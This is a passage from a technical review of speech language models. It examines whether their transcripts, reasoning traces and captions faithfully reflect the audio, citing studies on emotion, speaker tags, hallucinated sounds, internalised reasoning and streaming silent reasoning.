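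When a model speaks its reply, tone can also pass from the user's voice to the model's. Arora and colleagues compared their CoT dialogue model with two cascades and a direct model. For each line of dialogue, they used an emotion recogniser to turn each system's spoken reply and the human's actual reply into vectors, and ranked the four systems by how closely their vectors matched the human's. The average ranks, where 1 is best, were:

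| System | Average emotion rank |
|---|---|
| CoT model | 1.77 |
| Cascade, fine-tuned | 2.57 |
| Direct model | 2.59 |
| Cascade, not fine-tuned | 3.08 |

The CoT model may lead because its last step can still draw on the user's audio, while the speech synthesiser in a cascade receives only the written reply and a sample of the voice to imitate. If the user sounds upset, the CoT model can respond in a gentler voice, and neither the transcript nor the written reply would show why.

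But the systems also differed in several other ways. The CoT model also trained on about 2,000 hours of Fisher conversations, and its software chose the clearest of ten spoken versions, which may have affected the emotion vectors. The cascades used a different model to write their replies, and a cheerful reply read aloud will probably sound more cheerful than a sad one. A close match with the human's reply also doesn't prove that the system responded to the user's tone. The direct model also had the user's audio but ranked no better than the fine-tuned cascade, so access to the audio can't be the whole explanation.

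A cleaner test would keep the transcript and the written reply fixed and replace the user's audio with the same words spoken in a different tone. Any consistent change in the spoken reply would then have to come from audio information that bypassed the text.

### Writing down who spoke

Models respond readily to tone once the prompt describes it in words, so one remedy is to add such descriptions to the transcript. It might read "They sold the ship (sarcastic)", which a user could check against the recording and correct. But Ambilduke and colleagues' results suggest that adding information can also change the behaviour the transcript is supposed to document. For example, the model might treat a speaker differently if the transcript described them as elderly.

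Speaker names are a simpler addition, and some questions can't be answered without them. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) tested this in *HEAR Who Said What* with recordings of several people talking. For some clips, they made a second version in which one line is spoken in another participant's voice. The words and their order stay the same, but the correct answer changes, so a model that ignores voices must get at least one version wrong.

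They also trained a model, A2R, from Qwen3-Omni. It writes a transcript with a tag for each speaker, then reasons from it. Its reward in training depended on the final answer, the format, and the transcript. The transcript checks included whether the words had the right tags, the number of speakers was right, and the turns were in order. The training data also included voice-swapped clips. The table gives accuracy in per cent on two kinds of question.

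| Model | Same speaker? Original clip | Same speaker? Both versions | Order of events, original clip | Order of events, both versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.2 | 47.6 | 91.3 | 51.3 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 59.5 | 8.6 | 57.4 | 15.7 |
| A2R | 91.6 | 70.8 | 84.9 | 66.9 |
| *Guessing* | 20 | 4 | 20 | 4 |

Gemini's scores roughly halve when it has to get both versions right, which suggests that it often inferred the speaker from what the person said. A2R's scores fall much less. Rewarding only the final answer gave worse results. The model trained this way kept track of people with descriptions such as "high pitch", which Lee and colleagues think led it to confuse them. Consistent tags avoid this problem, much as consistent names helped speech models with spoken logic puzzles.

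The tags let a reader check information taken from the voice. But A2R still did better than the original model on most of the benchmarks when the prompt didn't ask for a transcript. It had evidently learned to distinguish speakers internally, so its answers may not depend on the tags it writes. An experimenter could test this by swapping two tags in the transcript without changing the audio and checking whether the answer changes.

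### A vector beside the words

Cui, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Modality Gap from the Input Side*, kept the transcript as plain text and added the rest of the voice in another form. Their system, TextPro-SLM, uses an adapted version of Whisper that produces a transcript and, for each token, a vector of numbers. Another network has to reconstruct the sound from the two together, which trains the vectors to keep details that the words omit. The system then averages the vectors and places the result, p, before the words y₁ to y_T. The language model receives

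[p; y₁; …; y_T]

and never the audio itself. On average, the 7-billion-parameter version identified emotion, gender, age and accent correctly 64.8% of the time, compared with 58.7% for Qwen2.5-Omni. Inserting a vector after every few tokens, so that the model could follow changes within a sentence, raised this only to 65.8%.

A person can read the words but not p, though probes can decode some of what the vectors contain. One identified the speaker with 87.8% accuracy and the emotion with 69.6%. Nothing limits the vectors to tone, and since they have to help reconstruct the sound, they may also carry traces of the word "ship" when the transcript has "sheep". Correcting the transcript would leave those traces in place, as it would in the sound codes that Min and colleagues added to their cascade.

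The design does make outputs easier to trace in one respect, because everything from the voice that isn't in the words enters through a single vector. A developer could keep the text fixed, replace the vector with one from an angrier recording, and see how the answer changes. Using the same neutral vector for every recording would turn the system into an ordinary cascade. A typical CoT model has no separate vector to replace, because its audio representations carry the words and the tone together.

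### Scores that miss the same errors

A metric that compares a translation with the source transcript can miss what the transcript leaves out, just as the translator in a cascade can. Züfle, Liu and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Why We Need Speech to Evaluate Speech Translation*, using ContraProST's prosody pairs. A text-only metric scores the same translation higher for both recordings in a pair, so its choice is correct for only one of them. Its accuracy was exactly 50% in German, Spanish and Japanese.

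Papi and colleagues compared cascades and single models, and their main scores came from metrics of this kind. If a single model had translated intonation better than the cascades, those scores would not have reflected it.

Giving a metric the audio hasn't solved the problem. BLASER, which compares speech with its translation directly, was correct on about 51% of the prosody pairs. Züfle and colleagues trained their own speech-based metrics and also used Qwen2.5-Omni as a judge, but none of these was reliable on gender or prosody. They suggest this is because some encoders discard the relevant sound, some metrics make little use of the source, and the training data contains too few examples where the voice matters.

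Züfle and colleagues tested the second reason by pairing translations with the wrong recordings. For their two metrics that used only speech, the correlation with human ratings fell by just 2.4 and 3.1 points, so the scores had depended on little besides the translation itself. The correlation for Qwen2.5-Omni fell by 28.1 points, which shows that it did use the recordings. A probe could also accurately identify the speaker's gender from the model's internal states, but the model's scores didn't reflect whether the translation had the right gender. Züfle and colleagues advise against using any of these metrics to judge gender agreement or prosody. Someone who knows both languages still has to listen to the recording to find out whether "diventata" is right.

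## Are reasoning traces about audio true to the recording?

Some audio models write a reasoning trace before they answer a question about a recording. A trace might read, "A siren gets louder and a dog barks, so an ambulance is approaching." Anyone can listen to the recording to check whether a siren gets louder and a dog barks. An experimenter can also remove the siren from the recording, or the sentence from the trace, and see whether the answer changes. Researchers can therefore test both whether the trace is grounded in the recording and whether the answer depends on the trace.

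### Editing the trace and the recording

Jain, Mousavi and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Faithfulness in Large Audio Language Models*, adapted the four tests that Lanham and colleagues devised for text models. In the version posted in September 2025, they edited only the traces. They tested Qwen2-Audio and SALMONN on two sets of questions, SAKURA and MMAR. SAKURA's questions are about animal sounds and a speaker's gender, language and emotion. MMAR has 1,000 questions about speech, music and other sounds from real videos, and many need several steps of reasoning.

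The team measured consistency, the share of answers that stayed the same after they edited the trace. Consistency fell steadily as they replaced more of the trace with dots, and sharply as they cut sentences from the end. It also fell when they inserted mistakes and let the model continue from them. Paraphrasing lowered consistency at first and then made little further difference. They concluded that the models' traces generally appear faithful.

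These edits test whether the trace affects the answer. They can't show whether the trace is true to the recording, because the recording stays the same.

A trace can influence the answer and still be wrong about the recording. Suppose a model is given a silent recording and asked which animal is mooing. It writes, "The recording contains the deep call of a cow", and answers "cow". If changing "cow" to "bull" in the trace changes the answer, the trace influences the answer. The trace may even be faithful, because it gives the basis on which the model answered, but it is still false about the recording. A reader who checks only whether the answer follows from the trace would miss this error.

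Changing the recording could expose a different weakness. Suppose a dog barks while a voice says "This is a cat", and the model answers "cat". The model has used the recording but relied on the words instead of the bark, much as other models rely on words when they judge emotion. A trace that reads "A voice says this is a cat" accurately explains the mistake, while one that reads "I can hear meowing" does not. The model could give the same wrong answer with either trace, so the answer alone doesn't show whether the trace is accurate.

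### What these tests leave open

The invented cow is a realistic risk, because a question often reveals what the recording contains. In *All That Glitters Is Not Audio*, Foo, Yang and colleagues (2026) quote an example from MMAU, a widely used set of multiple-choice questions about recordings. The question is about the source of "the moo sound", so any trace that answers it will probably mention a cow, whether or not the model receives the audio. They also tested eight models on MMAU without any audio, and on average the models kept about 65% of their accuracy. Audio Flamingo 3 kept the most, scoring 75.0% with the audio and 60.9% without it. Guessing would give 25%.

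This complicates any test that replaces a recording with silence and scores how similar the new trace is to the original. A high score may only reflect the question, which stays the same. To interpret it, we would also need to score two traces that the model writes for the same recording, which shows how high the score can realistically go. We would then need to score traces for the same question and two unrelated recordings. If these were as similar as the original and silent traces, the measure would mostly be detecting the shared question. Foo and colleagues also prefer to leave the audio out, because silence can disturb a model's output. Even so, a trace that describes specific sounds in a silent recording is wrong, whatever its similarity score.

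The results of editing traces also need careful interpretation. Qwen2-Audio performs poorly on MMAR, and a model that is close to guessing may change its answer after almost any change to the prompt. Its low consistency would then be weak evidence that the content of the trace affects its answers. The paraphrasing results weaken this objection, because answers stayed fairly stable even though rewording a trace also changes the prompt. Cutting sentences from the end of a trace is a problem for a different reason, which is that many traces state the answer in their last sentence. If the model's answer changes when that sentence is removed, this may show only that the model copies an answer it has already written.

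Even with a strong model, an answer that follows an edited trace shows that the trace can steer the model, not that the trace alone produced the original answer. The same limit applies to edited transcripts. Testing whether the trace alone was responsible takes two more runs, one with the recording but no trace, and one with the original trace but silence in place of the recording. If both runs give the original answer, either the trace or the recording could have produced it, and the trace was not the only cause.

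### Counting invented sounds

A more direct way to check whether traces are grounded is to list the sounds they mention and compare them with the recording. Mao, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *When Scaling Fails*, did this for MMAR with a method called CAFE. Gemini 3 Pro first described each recording, then sorted the sounds in the model's trace into groups:

- *matched*: the sound is there, and the trace uses it correctly to answer the question;
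- *hallucinated*: the sound is not there, or the trace misidentifies it;
- *misused*: the sound is there, but the trace draws a wrong conclusion from it;
- *neutral*: the sound is there but doesn't matter for the answer.

Gemini also counted *missed* sounds, which the model needed for the answer but left out of its trace. The first three columns of figures in the table are percentages of the sounds mentioned. The fourth is the percentage of needed sounds that the trace left out.

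| Model | Matched | Hallucinated | Misused | Missed | Accuracy on MMAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | 8.3 | 56.5 | 28.6 | 81.0 | 29.9 |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 41.4 | 26.0 | 23.2 | 52.9 | 56.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 31.7 | 29.6 | 28.7 | 57.4 | 55.2 |
| Step-Audio-R1 | 53.1 | 24.8 | 12.4 | 6.8 | 67.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 54.8 | 19.3 | 16.0 | 33.2 | 66.3 |
| MPAR² | 63.5 | 23.1 | 7.7 | 30.6 | 60.3 |

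Jain and colleagues, who also used MMAR, edited the traces of two models, one of which was Qwen2-Audio. Its answers changed when they altered its traces, yet by Mao and colleagues' count, more than half of the sounds in its traces were invented or misidentified. So a trace can influence the answer without reporting the recording correctly. Audio Flamingo 3 and Qwen2.5-Omni did better, but more than a quarter of the sounds they mentioned were wrong, and they missed over half of the sounds they needed. These counts are better evidence about grounding than a similarity score would be, because they come from ordinary recordings and compare the trace with what was in them. But they depend on Gemini's descriptions, so if Gemini misses a faint siren, a trace that correctly mentions it may be counted as hallucinating. Replacing Gemini with GPT-5 changed the results by no more than 2.1%, though both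 models could make the same mistakes.

In the open models whose traces Mao and colleagues compared by length, longer traces contained a smaller share of matched sounds and were less often followed by a right answer. Mao and colleagues call this "audio perception decay" and describe errors building up as the text grows. Difficult questions may also produce both longer traces and more mistakes. Forcing the same model to write short and long traces for the same question would help separate the two explanations.

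The paper's own model, MPAR², was trained from Qwen2.5-Omni with rewards for accurate perception and valid reasoning. The share of matched sounds doubled, mostly because the model misused fewer sounds. The share of hallucinated sounds in its traces fell only from 29.6% to 23.1%.

### Grading a trace without testing its influence

*Beyond Accuracy* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) introduces ARIA-Rubrics, which combines six scores for a trace. One score uses CLAP, a model that measures how well a phrase matches a sound, to check each sound the trace names against the recording. Others measure whether the steps follow from one another and how much of the vocabulary concerns sound. Li and colleagues use the results to identify three kinds of trace: "reasoning" that leads to the answer, "scaffolding" that has the right structure but little content, and "decoration" that has no effect on the answer.

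Their scores do reveal problems that accuracy alone does not. In one example, a model correctly identified an accent, but the only reason its trace gave was the accent's name. Qwen2.5-Omni described relevant features of the speech and reasoned from them, but chose the wrong accent because its knowledge of Indian English was too limited.

Li and colleagues' method does not fully support the label "decoration". They apply it to models with high accuracy and low scores, without editing the traces to see whether the answers change. One of their scores measures whether each step makes the right answer more predictable to a small text model. This shows how informative the step is to that model, not how much it influenced the model that generated it.

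*The Interspeech 2026 Audio Reasoning Challenge* (2026) describes the first contest to grade audio models' reasoning as well as their answers. According to *Audio-Cogito* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro turned a reference chain of reasoning for each MMAR question into five criteria, and GPT-4o judged whether a trace met them. A trace with a wrong final answer scored zero. This method rewards traces that resemble a good explanation, and Jacovi and Goldberg advise against using that resemblance to test faithfulness. Scoring all wrong answers as zero also makes it hard to identify cases where the trace reports every sound correctly but the model still chooses the wrong option, which a developer may most want to study.

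### "Let me listen again"

A trace can also describe acts of listening. Kim, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Long Listening Thoughts*, trained Qwen2.5-Omni on traces in which phrases such as "Let me listen again" introduce a check or correction of earlier reasoning. A text-only model wrote these passages without the audio, using a detailed description of the recording that other programs had made. Another text model checked the results against the same description.

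The training raised Qwen2.5-Omni's accuracy on MMAR from 56.7% to 63.7%. But Qwen2.5-Omni learned the phrase "Let me listen again" from text written by a model that could not process audio. Qwen2.5-Omni does have the recording in its input, so it may use the sound more after writing the phrase, but the phrase itself is not evidence that it does. An experimenter could test this by replacing the recording right after the phrase and checking whether the next sentences in the trace describe the new sound.

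Other training methods do even less to encourage accurate reasoning traces. Those reviewed by Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) in *What Does LALM Post-training Learn?* reward only the final answer. The researchers trained Qwen2-Audio with one such method, and its accuracy on MMAU rose by 14.8 points when tested with real audio and by 11.2 points when tested with silence instead. Another copy, trained with only silence as audio, improved by 7.6 points when tested on real recordings.

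Some of this improvement came from better formatting. The share of the model's answers on real recordings that matched none of the options fell from 17.2% before training to 7.6% after. A model can learn to choose a listed option without using the audio, and this will also raise its score on silence. These results cover only the answers. But if a model can get much of its reward without the recording, training does little to make its trace describe the recording correctly.

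Developers have begun to address this. *Step-Audio-R1 Technical Report* (2025) blames earlier failures on "textual surrogate reasoning", meaning that models reason from transcripts or captions instead of from the sound. The model's training gradually shifts its traces towards acoustic properties. By Mao and colleagues' count, the resulting model missed very few of the sounds it needed, but about a quarter of the sounds it mentioned were wrong. *AudioRSI* (2026) uses a critic to compare traces. In one case, the critic rejected a trace that inferred a train station from a train that wasn't in the recording. Such a critic can make traces match the recording more closely, but it does not test whether the answer depended on the trace.

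### Deleting one sound at a time

Replacing a recording with silence removes every sound at once, so it can't show which sound an answer relied on. Two separate works from late 2026, both called TRACE, test whether a model's answer depends on the right part of the recording. Despite the name, neither examines written reasoning, but their tests matter here because a trace could name the right sound even if the answer depended on another.

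In November, Zhang, Li and Du (2026), in *Right Answers, Inconsistent Evidence*, built 3,456 mixtures of two or three sounds and asked eight models whether a certain sound was present. The models did not write anything. The researchers read the scores for the two possible answers and calculated

M = log p(present) − log p(absent).

They then deleted one sound at a time and recalculated M. If a model can tell whether a door is creaking, M should be higher for every version that contains the creak than for the version without it.

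Qwen3-Omni failed this test on a mixture of a creaking door and footsteps:

| Recording | Is there a creak? | M |
|---|---|---|
| Creak and footsteps | Yes | 3.63 |
| Footsteps only | No | 2.87 |
| Creak only | Yes | 0.88 |

The model correctly said that the full mixture contained a creak. Deleting the creak lowered M, but deleting the footsteps lowered it far more. The model was also more confident about a creak when given only the footsteps than when given only the creak. A simple before-and-after check on the creak would not reveal this, and would suggest that the model had used the creak.

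Of 18,911 correct answers across all models, 6.3% failed in this way. Checking only whether M fell when the queried sound disappeared would have missed 42.5% of these failures. The failure rate rose from 4.9% to 8.4% as the other sounds became louder, even among mixtures that the models answered correctly at every level.

The 6.3% figure counts only cases in which the scores were in the wrong order. In 27.3% of the correct cases, the model still answered "present" after Zhang and colleagues deleted the sound. Most of these models gave the version without the sound a lower score, but not low enough to change the answer. A different cut-off would correct any one of those cases, but a single cut-off might not correct them all. A user who sees only the answers would encounter the higher error rate.

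The earlier *TRACE*, from October, is a benchmark of 7,000 yes-or-no questions about artificial sound scenes. Morais, Kim and colleagues (2026) used it to ask five models whether sounds occurred, in what order, and how often. To find out which parts of a ten-second recording mattered, they silenced half-second pieces in different orders and averaged each piece's effect on the score for the model's answer. These averages estimate *Shapley values*, which divide the credit for a joint result among its contributors.

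They call an answer grounded if the relevant sound received more credit than its length alone would predict:

D = (share of credit on the relevant sound) / (share of the recording it occupies) > 1.

If a siren lasts two seconds out of ten and receives 30% of the credit, D is 0.3/0.2, or 1.5. By this standard, between 66.6% and 72.5% of each model's wrong answers were grounded. Morais and colleagues conclude that the models often find the right sound and then misinterpret it. This agrees with Mao and colleagues' counts, which include many misused sounds. So a trace could correctly report a dog and a door and still get their order wrong.

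The standard is lenient, though, because a sound passes if it receives slightly more credit than average. The measure also hardly separates right answers from wrong ones. For Qwen3-Omni, 72.4% of all answers were grounded, compared with 72.5% of the wrong ones. Morais and colleagues warn that their method is a diagnostic and not a causal account, and that its estimates are too rough to interpret for individual questions.

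Their paired recordings provide firmer evidence. When they changed a scene in a way that changed the correct answer, for instance by reversing the order of two sounds, no model responded properly more than 45.9% of the time. When they made changes that should not have mattered, such as replacing the background, the models switched their answers in 9.3% to 20.1% of cases. Either result can undermine a trace. For example, if the order of two sounds has no effect on the answer, a sentence about their order does not explain the answer, even if the sentence is true.

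### A detector trained to follow its stated evidence

The studies so far test models after training. Xiao and Dang (2026), in *VeriSpoof*, tried to build the link from text to answer into the training itself. Their model, released in November 2026, detects speech deepfakes, and they intended its explanations for forensic work. It can answer directly, or it can write statements in fixed fields and then a decision:

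1. *Observations* describe measurable properties such as the speech level, clipping and the amount of background noise.
2. *Channel status* describes the recording conditions, such as echo or compression.
3. *Location* gives the seconds that contain synthetic speech, or "none".
4. *Source profile* describes the kind of program that produced the speech.
5. The *decision* is "spoof" if the location field names at least one span, and "genuine" if it doesn't.

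Each kind of statement can be checked without the model. A program measures the noise and the speech level in the audio. The test recordings come with labels for checking the locations and sources. Only the location is supposed to determine the decision.

Xiao and Dang recognised that the model could write correct statements but still decide from the audio without using them. They therefore added *counterfactual training*. In 20% of the training examples with explanations, they reversed the stated location, replacing a labelled span with "none" or "none" with a span. They trained the model only on the decision that followed, so it learned to follow the stated location without learning to write false ones.

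Xiao and Dang tested this by editing explanations after training. Without counterfactual training, the model still answered "spoof" for 42% of recordings from one test set when the edited text said nothing was synthetic. With counterfactual training, its decisions followed the edit on every test set. Its decisions also followed a reversed location in new wording 99.5% of the time, compared with 73.8% without the training. Contradicting the statements about noise or recording conditions never changed the decision, as they intended.

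Writing the statements also improved detection. In PartialEdit, where only part of a genuine recording has been replaced, the model caught 99.6% of the fakes after writing an explanation and 78.4% when it answered directly. Xiao and Dang argue that the model summarises the whole recording when it answers directly, whereas writing the location makes it inspect the recording piece by piece. This suggests that the written step did more than justify a decision the model would have made anyway, at least for those fakes.

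The edits do not test the link from audio to location. The model might detect that a recording is fake, then name a span because its training requires one. Its accuracy in naming spans gives some indication of how well they are grounded in the audio. The usual measure is intersection over union, the time the stated and true spans share divided by the total time they cover together. If the fake speech runs from second 2 to second 3 and the model names 2.5 to 3.5, the result is 0.5/1.5, or 0.33. VeriSpoof scored about 0.6 on two test sets with one or a few fake spans per recording, but 0.25 on PartialSpoof, which has many short ones, though 91.2% of its decisions on PartialSpoof were correct.

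A decision can follow from the stated evidence and be right even though that evidence is mostly wrong, because under the rule any named span leads to "spoof", wherever it is. An analyst who played the named seconds might hear only genuine speech.

In a real case, nobody has labels that show which seconds are synthetic. The analyst can measure the noise and speech level, and VeriSpoof's statements about these are usually correct, but they have no bearing on the decision. The location of the synthetic speech does affect the decision, but she can't verify it with a simple measurement. Correct statements about noise show that the model can describe a recording, which is weak support for its statements about forgery.

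Counterfactual training teaches VeriSpoof to follow the text even when the recording contradicts it. The noisy training that Romero-Díaz and colleagues gave their translation model did the opposite, teaching it to resist false text. Following the text makes VeriSpoof's decisions easier to trace because, as in a cascade, readers can see where an error entered. But, also as in a cascade, the model loses the chance to repair that error. If it wrongly writes "none", it will call a fake genuine, whatever its audio representations contain.

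The edits are evidence of how the decision responds to the written location in the wordings and test sets that Xiao and Dang tried. Testing whether the location responds to the audio would require editing the recording. An experimenter could take a clip with one synthetic word, restore the original word, and check whether the written span disappears. If the location does depend on the audio, moving the synthetic word to another part of the sentence should change the stated seconds to match.

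## Will the model's own intermediate text be there to read?

A reader can check a transcript only if the model writes one, and writing it keeps the user waiting. While developing their streaming dialogue system, Arora and colleagues measured this wait as the time from the end of the user's speech to the first piece of the spoken reply, divided by the length of the user's speech. The ratio was 2.95 for a CoT model that writes a transcript and a reply before it speaks, which means almost 12 seconds of silence after a four-second question. A direct model had a ratio of 0.75, or three seconds after the same question, though it also had no earlier turns of the conversation to process.

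The transcript also makes every training example and every response longer, which takes more computing power. Whether better translations still justify the extra computation depends on the training data.

### When translated speech becomes plentiful

In October 2025, Pareras and colleagues tested what happens to CoT's lead when recordings with translations are no longer scarce. They used SalamandraTA with speech units, the same basic design that Romero-Díaz and colleagues tested, on Catalan, English, French, German, Italian and Spanish.

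They had SalamandraTA itself translate the transcripts of about 6,000 hours of speech into the other languages, then filtered out poor translations and text in the wrong language. They trained separate CoT and direct models with none of this material, with all of it, and with four amounts in between. Without it, the scores on FLEURS were:

| Direction | Direct, BLEU | CoT, BLEU | Direct, xCOMET | CoT, xCOMET |
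|---|---|---|---|---|
| From English | 30.32 | 33.24 | 86.0 | 88.6 |
| Into English | 22.80 | 29.76 | 79.7 | 87.2 |
| Between other languages | 21.04 | 26.39 | 80.6 | 88.0 |

CoT led by about 5 BLEU and 7 xCOMET points on average. Its lead was smallest when the source language was English, which accounted for more than 46,000 of the roughly 55,000 hours of transcribed speech in the training data.

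CoT improved with the first 20% of the new training data, then declined as the team added more. Its transcripts did the same, with a word error rate that was lowest at 20% and ended up as much as 7.4% above its starting value, or 13% in a version also trained to write the new transcripts. Pareras and colleagues had suspected that repetition would do harm, because each recording appears once for every target language, always with the same transcript. Leaving those transcripts out of the training objective helped but didn't stop the decline.

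The direct model kept improving up to the full amount and needed about half the computing resources. It never beat CoT's best score, though it nearly matched that score from Catalan, which had the most new material.

The decline may be largely due to how the data was built. The data set repeats 6,000 hours of speech for five target languages, and a CoT model trained on 30,000 hours of different speech might have kept improving. Still, a developer who sees the two designs converge has to justify using twice the resources to produce a transcript.

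Dropping the transcript wouldn't automatically make the model better at using intonation. The new translations all came from written transcripts, so the speaker's voice never affected them. Pareras and colleagues expect that a model would need translations annotated for such vocal cues. A direct model trained on their data produces no intermediate text to read and has little advantage beyond speed and lower cost.

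### Training the transcript away

A model can also learn with transcripts and then stop writing them. Yuen, Tse and Zhu (2024), in *Internalizing ASR with Implicit Chain of Thought for Efficient Speech-to-Speech Conversational LLM*, started from a speech model called AnyGPT. They first trained it to transcribe the user, write a reply and then speak the reply. In a second stage they deleted the transcript from the training examples, one token at a time, starting from the beginning. If each word is one token, the example sentence shrinks like this:

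They sold the ship → sold the ship → the ship → ship → (nothing)

At training step t, the number of tokens removed from a transcript of K tokens is

s(t) = min(⌊t/T + o⌋, K)

T was 500, so one more token disappeared every 500 steps. The small random number o made the schedule run ahead for some examples.

The average delay before the model spoke fell from 1.09 to 0.87 seconds. Two language models compared the replies in pairs, using transcripts of the speech. The new model won 42.3% of comparisons with the version that still wrote transcripts, and 71.7% with a model trained on the conversations without transcripts. So transcripts helped during training even though the finished model didn't write them. The comparison doesn't show that removing them gradually was necessary, because the team didn't test a model that trained on full transcripts and then lost them all at once. A model with the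 written reply removed as well did worse, winning only 35.5% of comparisons with the one that kept its reply.

This kind of training is usually called *internalising*. A theoretical paper, *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought*, shows that a model can keep the learning advantage of written steps after the steps are removed. On tasks such as deciding whether a string has an odd or even number of ones, written steps cut the number of examples needed from exponential to polynomial, and the internalised version keeps this reduction. But neither work establishes what replaces the text inside a speech model. The model may still transcribe the speech in its hidden states, or it may have learned another way to get from the sound to the reply.

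Later designs cut more of the intermediate text. The method in *Efficient Chain-of-Modality Reasoning via Progressive Compression for Spoken Language Models* deletes the user's transcript entirely in the last stage of training and reduces the reasoning trace to fragments. In the paper's example, a sentence about starting with two apples and adding one more becomes "two apples one more". The model answered spoken maths questions 3% more accurately than with full traces, using 40% of the text tokens. Removing the trace altogether made the answers much worse, so the fragments seem to help the model.

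The fragments are also somewhat useful to a reader. If the user said "ten apples", the fragment reveals the mishearing. But a separate program chose which words to keep in the training data, based on how important they were in the written text. It had no information about which words the speech model relied on, so a missing word isn't evidence that the model ignored it.

*AURAL* (October 2026) explores latent reasoning, in which a model works through internal vectors instead of words. It starts with written traces from 683,000 utterances, and for dialogue these have to explain how the speaker's voice changes the reply. For instance, a shaky voice with long pauses is a reason to reassure the speaker before giving advice. An ordinary transcript lacks this information, but here the traces are used to teach the model to reason in a form that users can't read.

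According to *Cette IA apprend à parler sans savoir lire* (Guyot, 2026), Jack Dorsey's company Block trained its voice model Dessa without text and has not released it to the public. Any transcript for such a model would have to come from outside the model.

### Writing between stretches of speech

Other designers keep the text and fit it into the time available. The streaming system of Arora and colleagues writes a little text in every two-second block. The table shows the waiting ratio and a quality score assigned by Qwen2.5-Omni.

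| What the model writes | Waiting ratio | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, in blocks | 0.29 | 2.20 |
| Transcript, in blocks | 0.56 | 2.19 |
| Reply, in blocks | 0.56 | 3.24 |
| Transcript and reply, in blocks | 0.85 | 2.76 |
| Transcript and reply, after the whole turn | 2.95 | 4.02 |

A model with a ratio below 1 can keep up with the conversation. The model writing both texts just about does so, at least on the powerful H100 processor used for the test, so delay didn't force the team to drop the transcript. But the version without the transcript had higher ROUGE-1 scores, and the judge favoured it too. The model writing both texts was, however, best at reproducing the moments when people talk over each other, catching 71.5% of them against 66.8% for the reply-only version.

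These tests made conditions easier for the written text by supplying the true conversation up to each new block. In real use, a word misheard in one block could affect the next. Shorter blocks would cut the delay further, but with one-second blocks, ROUGE-L, another measure of word overlap with the human reply, fell from 15.8 to 7.1.

*Stitch* (2025) instead has the model write reasoning that the user doesn't hear while its speech is playing, since a piece of speech takes longer to play than to generate. If a piece lasts two seconds and takes half a second to generate, 1.5 seconds are left for reasoning. The method was as fast as models that wrote no reasoning, and scored 15% higher on maths. *Mini-Omni-Reasoner* (2025) mixes reasoning and speech more finely, alternating silent reasoning tokens with spoken ones.

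This changes how a developer has to read the log. With r for silent reasoning and y for speech, the model produces

r₁ → y₁ → r₂ → y₂ → …

The words in y₁ can depend on r₁ but not on r₂. Suppose the model says "about ninety" in y₁ before it works out 84 in r₂. Someone who collects all the reasoning into one trace and places it before the answer would see a correct calculation followed by a wrong number, and might wrongly conclude that the model ignored its reasoning.

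The French laboratory Kyutai combined this approach with reinforcement learning in *Voice of Reason* (September 2026). According to the abstract on Kyutai's *Papers* page, the team trained the speech model GLM-4-Voice on synthesised spoken questions, then rewarded it for correct answers. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the resulting model scored higher without extra reasoning tokens than earlier speech models had with them. Adding streaming reasoning raised its accuracy to 74.8%.

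Le Fil IA's *Kyutai lance Voice of Reason, un modèle vocal natif* (2026), a machine-written news summary, describes two released versions, one of which, "stitch", inserts short blocks of silent reasoning between spoken segments. The summary gives a slightly higher top score, 77.1%, and reports 95.7% for a cascade with a large text model. It also says the version without silent blocks took 36.4 seconds on average to answer. An answer that long probably includes much of the working, spoken aloud. So a model without a separate trace can still expose some of its steps, although here the listener hears them as part of the answer.

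The results weaken the practical case for silent reasoning, since reward training alone achieved much of what traces had been needed for, though the traces still added something. But a reward for correct answers does not directly train the model to keep the silent blocks readable or to make them match what the user said.

### Remarks made for the listener

A user may also hear something that sounds like reasoning but isn't the trace. *Spoken Language Models that Think Aloud* (Ao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system, built at Meta. The main model reasons in text that the user never receives, while a much smaller model, with half a billion parameters, fills the silence with one-sentence progress remarks.

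The smaller model makes its first remark from the user's question alone, before the main model has produced any reasoning. Later remarks draw on the main model's internal states at chosen points in the reasoning. If the speech runs out while the main model is still working, the system requests another remark. When the reasoning finishes, the system cancels any remarks still waiting. The same trace could therefore come with four remarks on a slow computer and two on a fast one, so a missing remark doesn't mean the main model skipped a step.

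The system adds these remarks to the main model's context before the model writes the final answer, so that the answer will be consistent with what the user has already heard. A premature remark, such as "So that makes twelve", could therefore make the model more likely to answer twelve. An experimenter could test this by changing a remark, keeping the hidden reasoning fixed, and checking whether the answer changes.

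The hidden trace also needs checking, because the model learned from traces that agree with the answers after them but did not produce those answers. DeepSeek-R1 wrote the reasoning for each training question, and the team discarded its reply and kept the one already in their dataset. They filtered out cases where the reasoning and the reply didn't match, and lightly rewrote the replies to fit the remarks. A match between the model's trace and its answer is therefore weak evidence that it uses the trace.

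### Whose transcript is on the screen?

In commercial voice products, a different model may also have written the transcript. OpenAI introduced two voice models for ChatGPT, GPT-Live-1 and GPT-Live-1 mini, on 8 July 2026 (Imperatrice, 2026, *ChatGPT s’améliore à l’oral*). Google followed in September with Gemini 3.8 Live. *Build real-time voice applications with Gemini 3.8 Live and 3.5 Transcribe*, by Thor Schaeff of Google (thorwebdev), describes Gemini 3.8 Live as a native speech-to-speech model and presents Gemini 3.5 Transcribe separately, as a dedicated speech-to-text model with an average word error rate of 4.0% on live speech.

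A developer could run two models side by side, one to answer the user and the other to caption the user's words. The term "native speech-to-speech" describes how a model takes in and produces sound, not where an application's captions come from. The source of the captions is also uncertain for GPT-Live-1.

If a separate recogniser writes the captions, they don't show what the voice model heard. The captions play no part in producing the reply, and the same is true of the output of a direct model's separate transcript decoder. A caption can read "They sold the ship" while the voice model, having heard "sheep", replies with advice about livestock. Captions and replies still tend to go wrong on the same recordings, because a noisy line affects both models. Suppose users read out 1,000 booking codes. The recogniser gets 30 wrong and the voice model gets 40 wrong, including 20 that both get wrong.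 Half of the voice model's mistakes would then appear next to a correct caption, and ten codes that it understood would have a wrong caption.

An application might also feed the captions back to the model as a record of the conversation, in which case they could influence later replies, though not the one already given. A developer can check for this by running the same recorded conversation several times with captions on and several times with them off. If the replies differ no more between the two conditions than within each, the captions probably have little effect.

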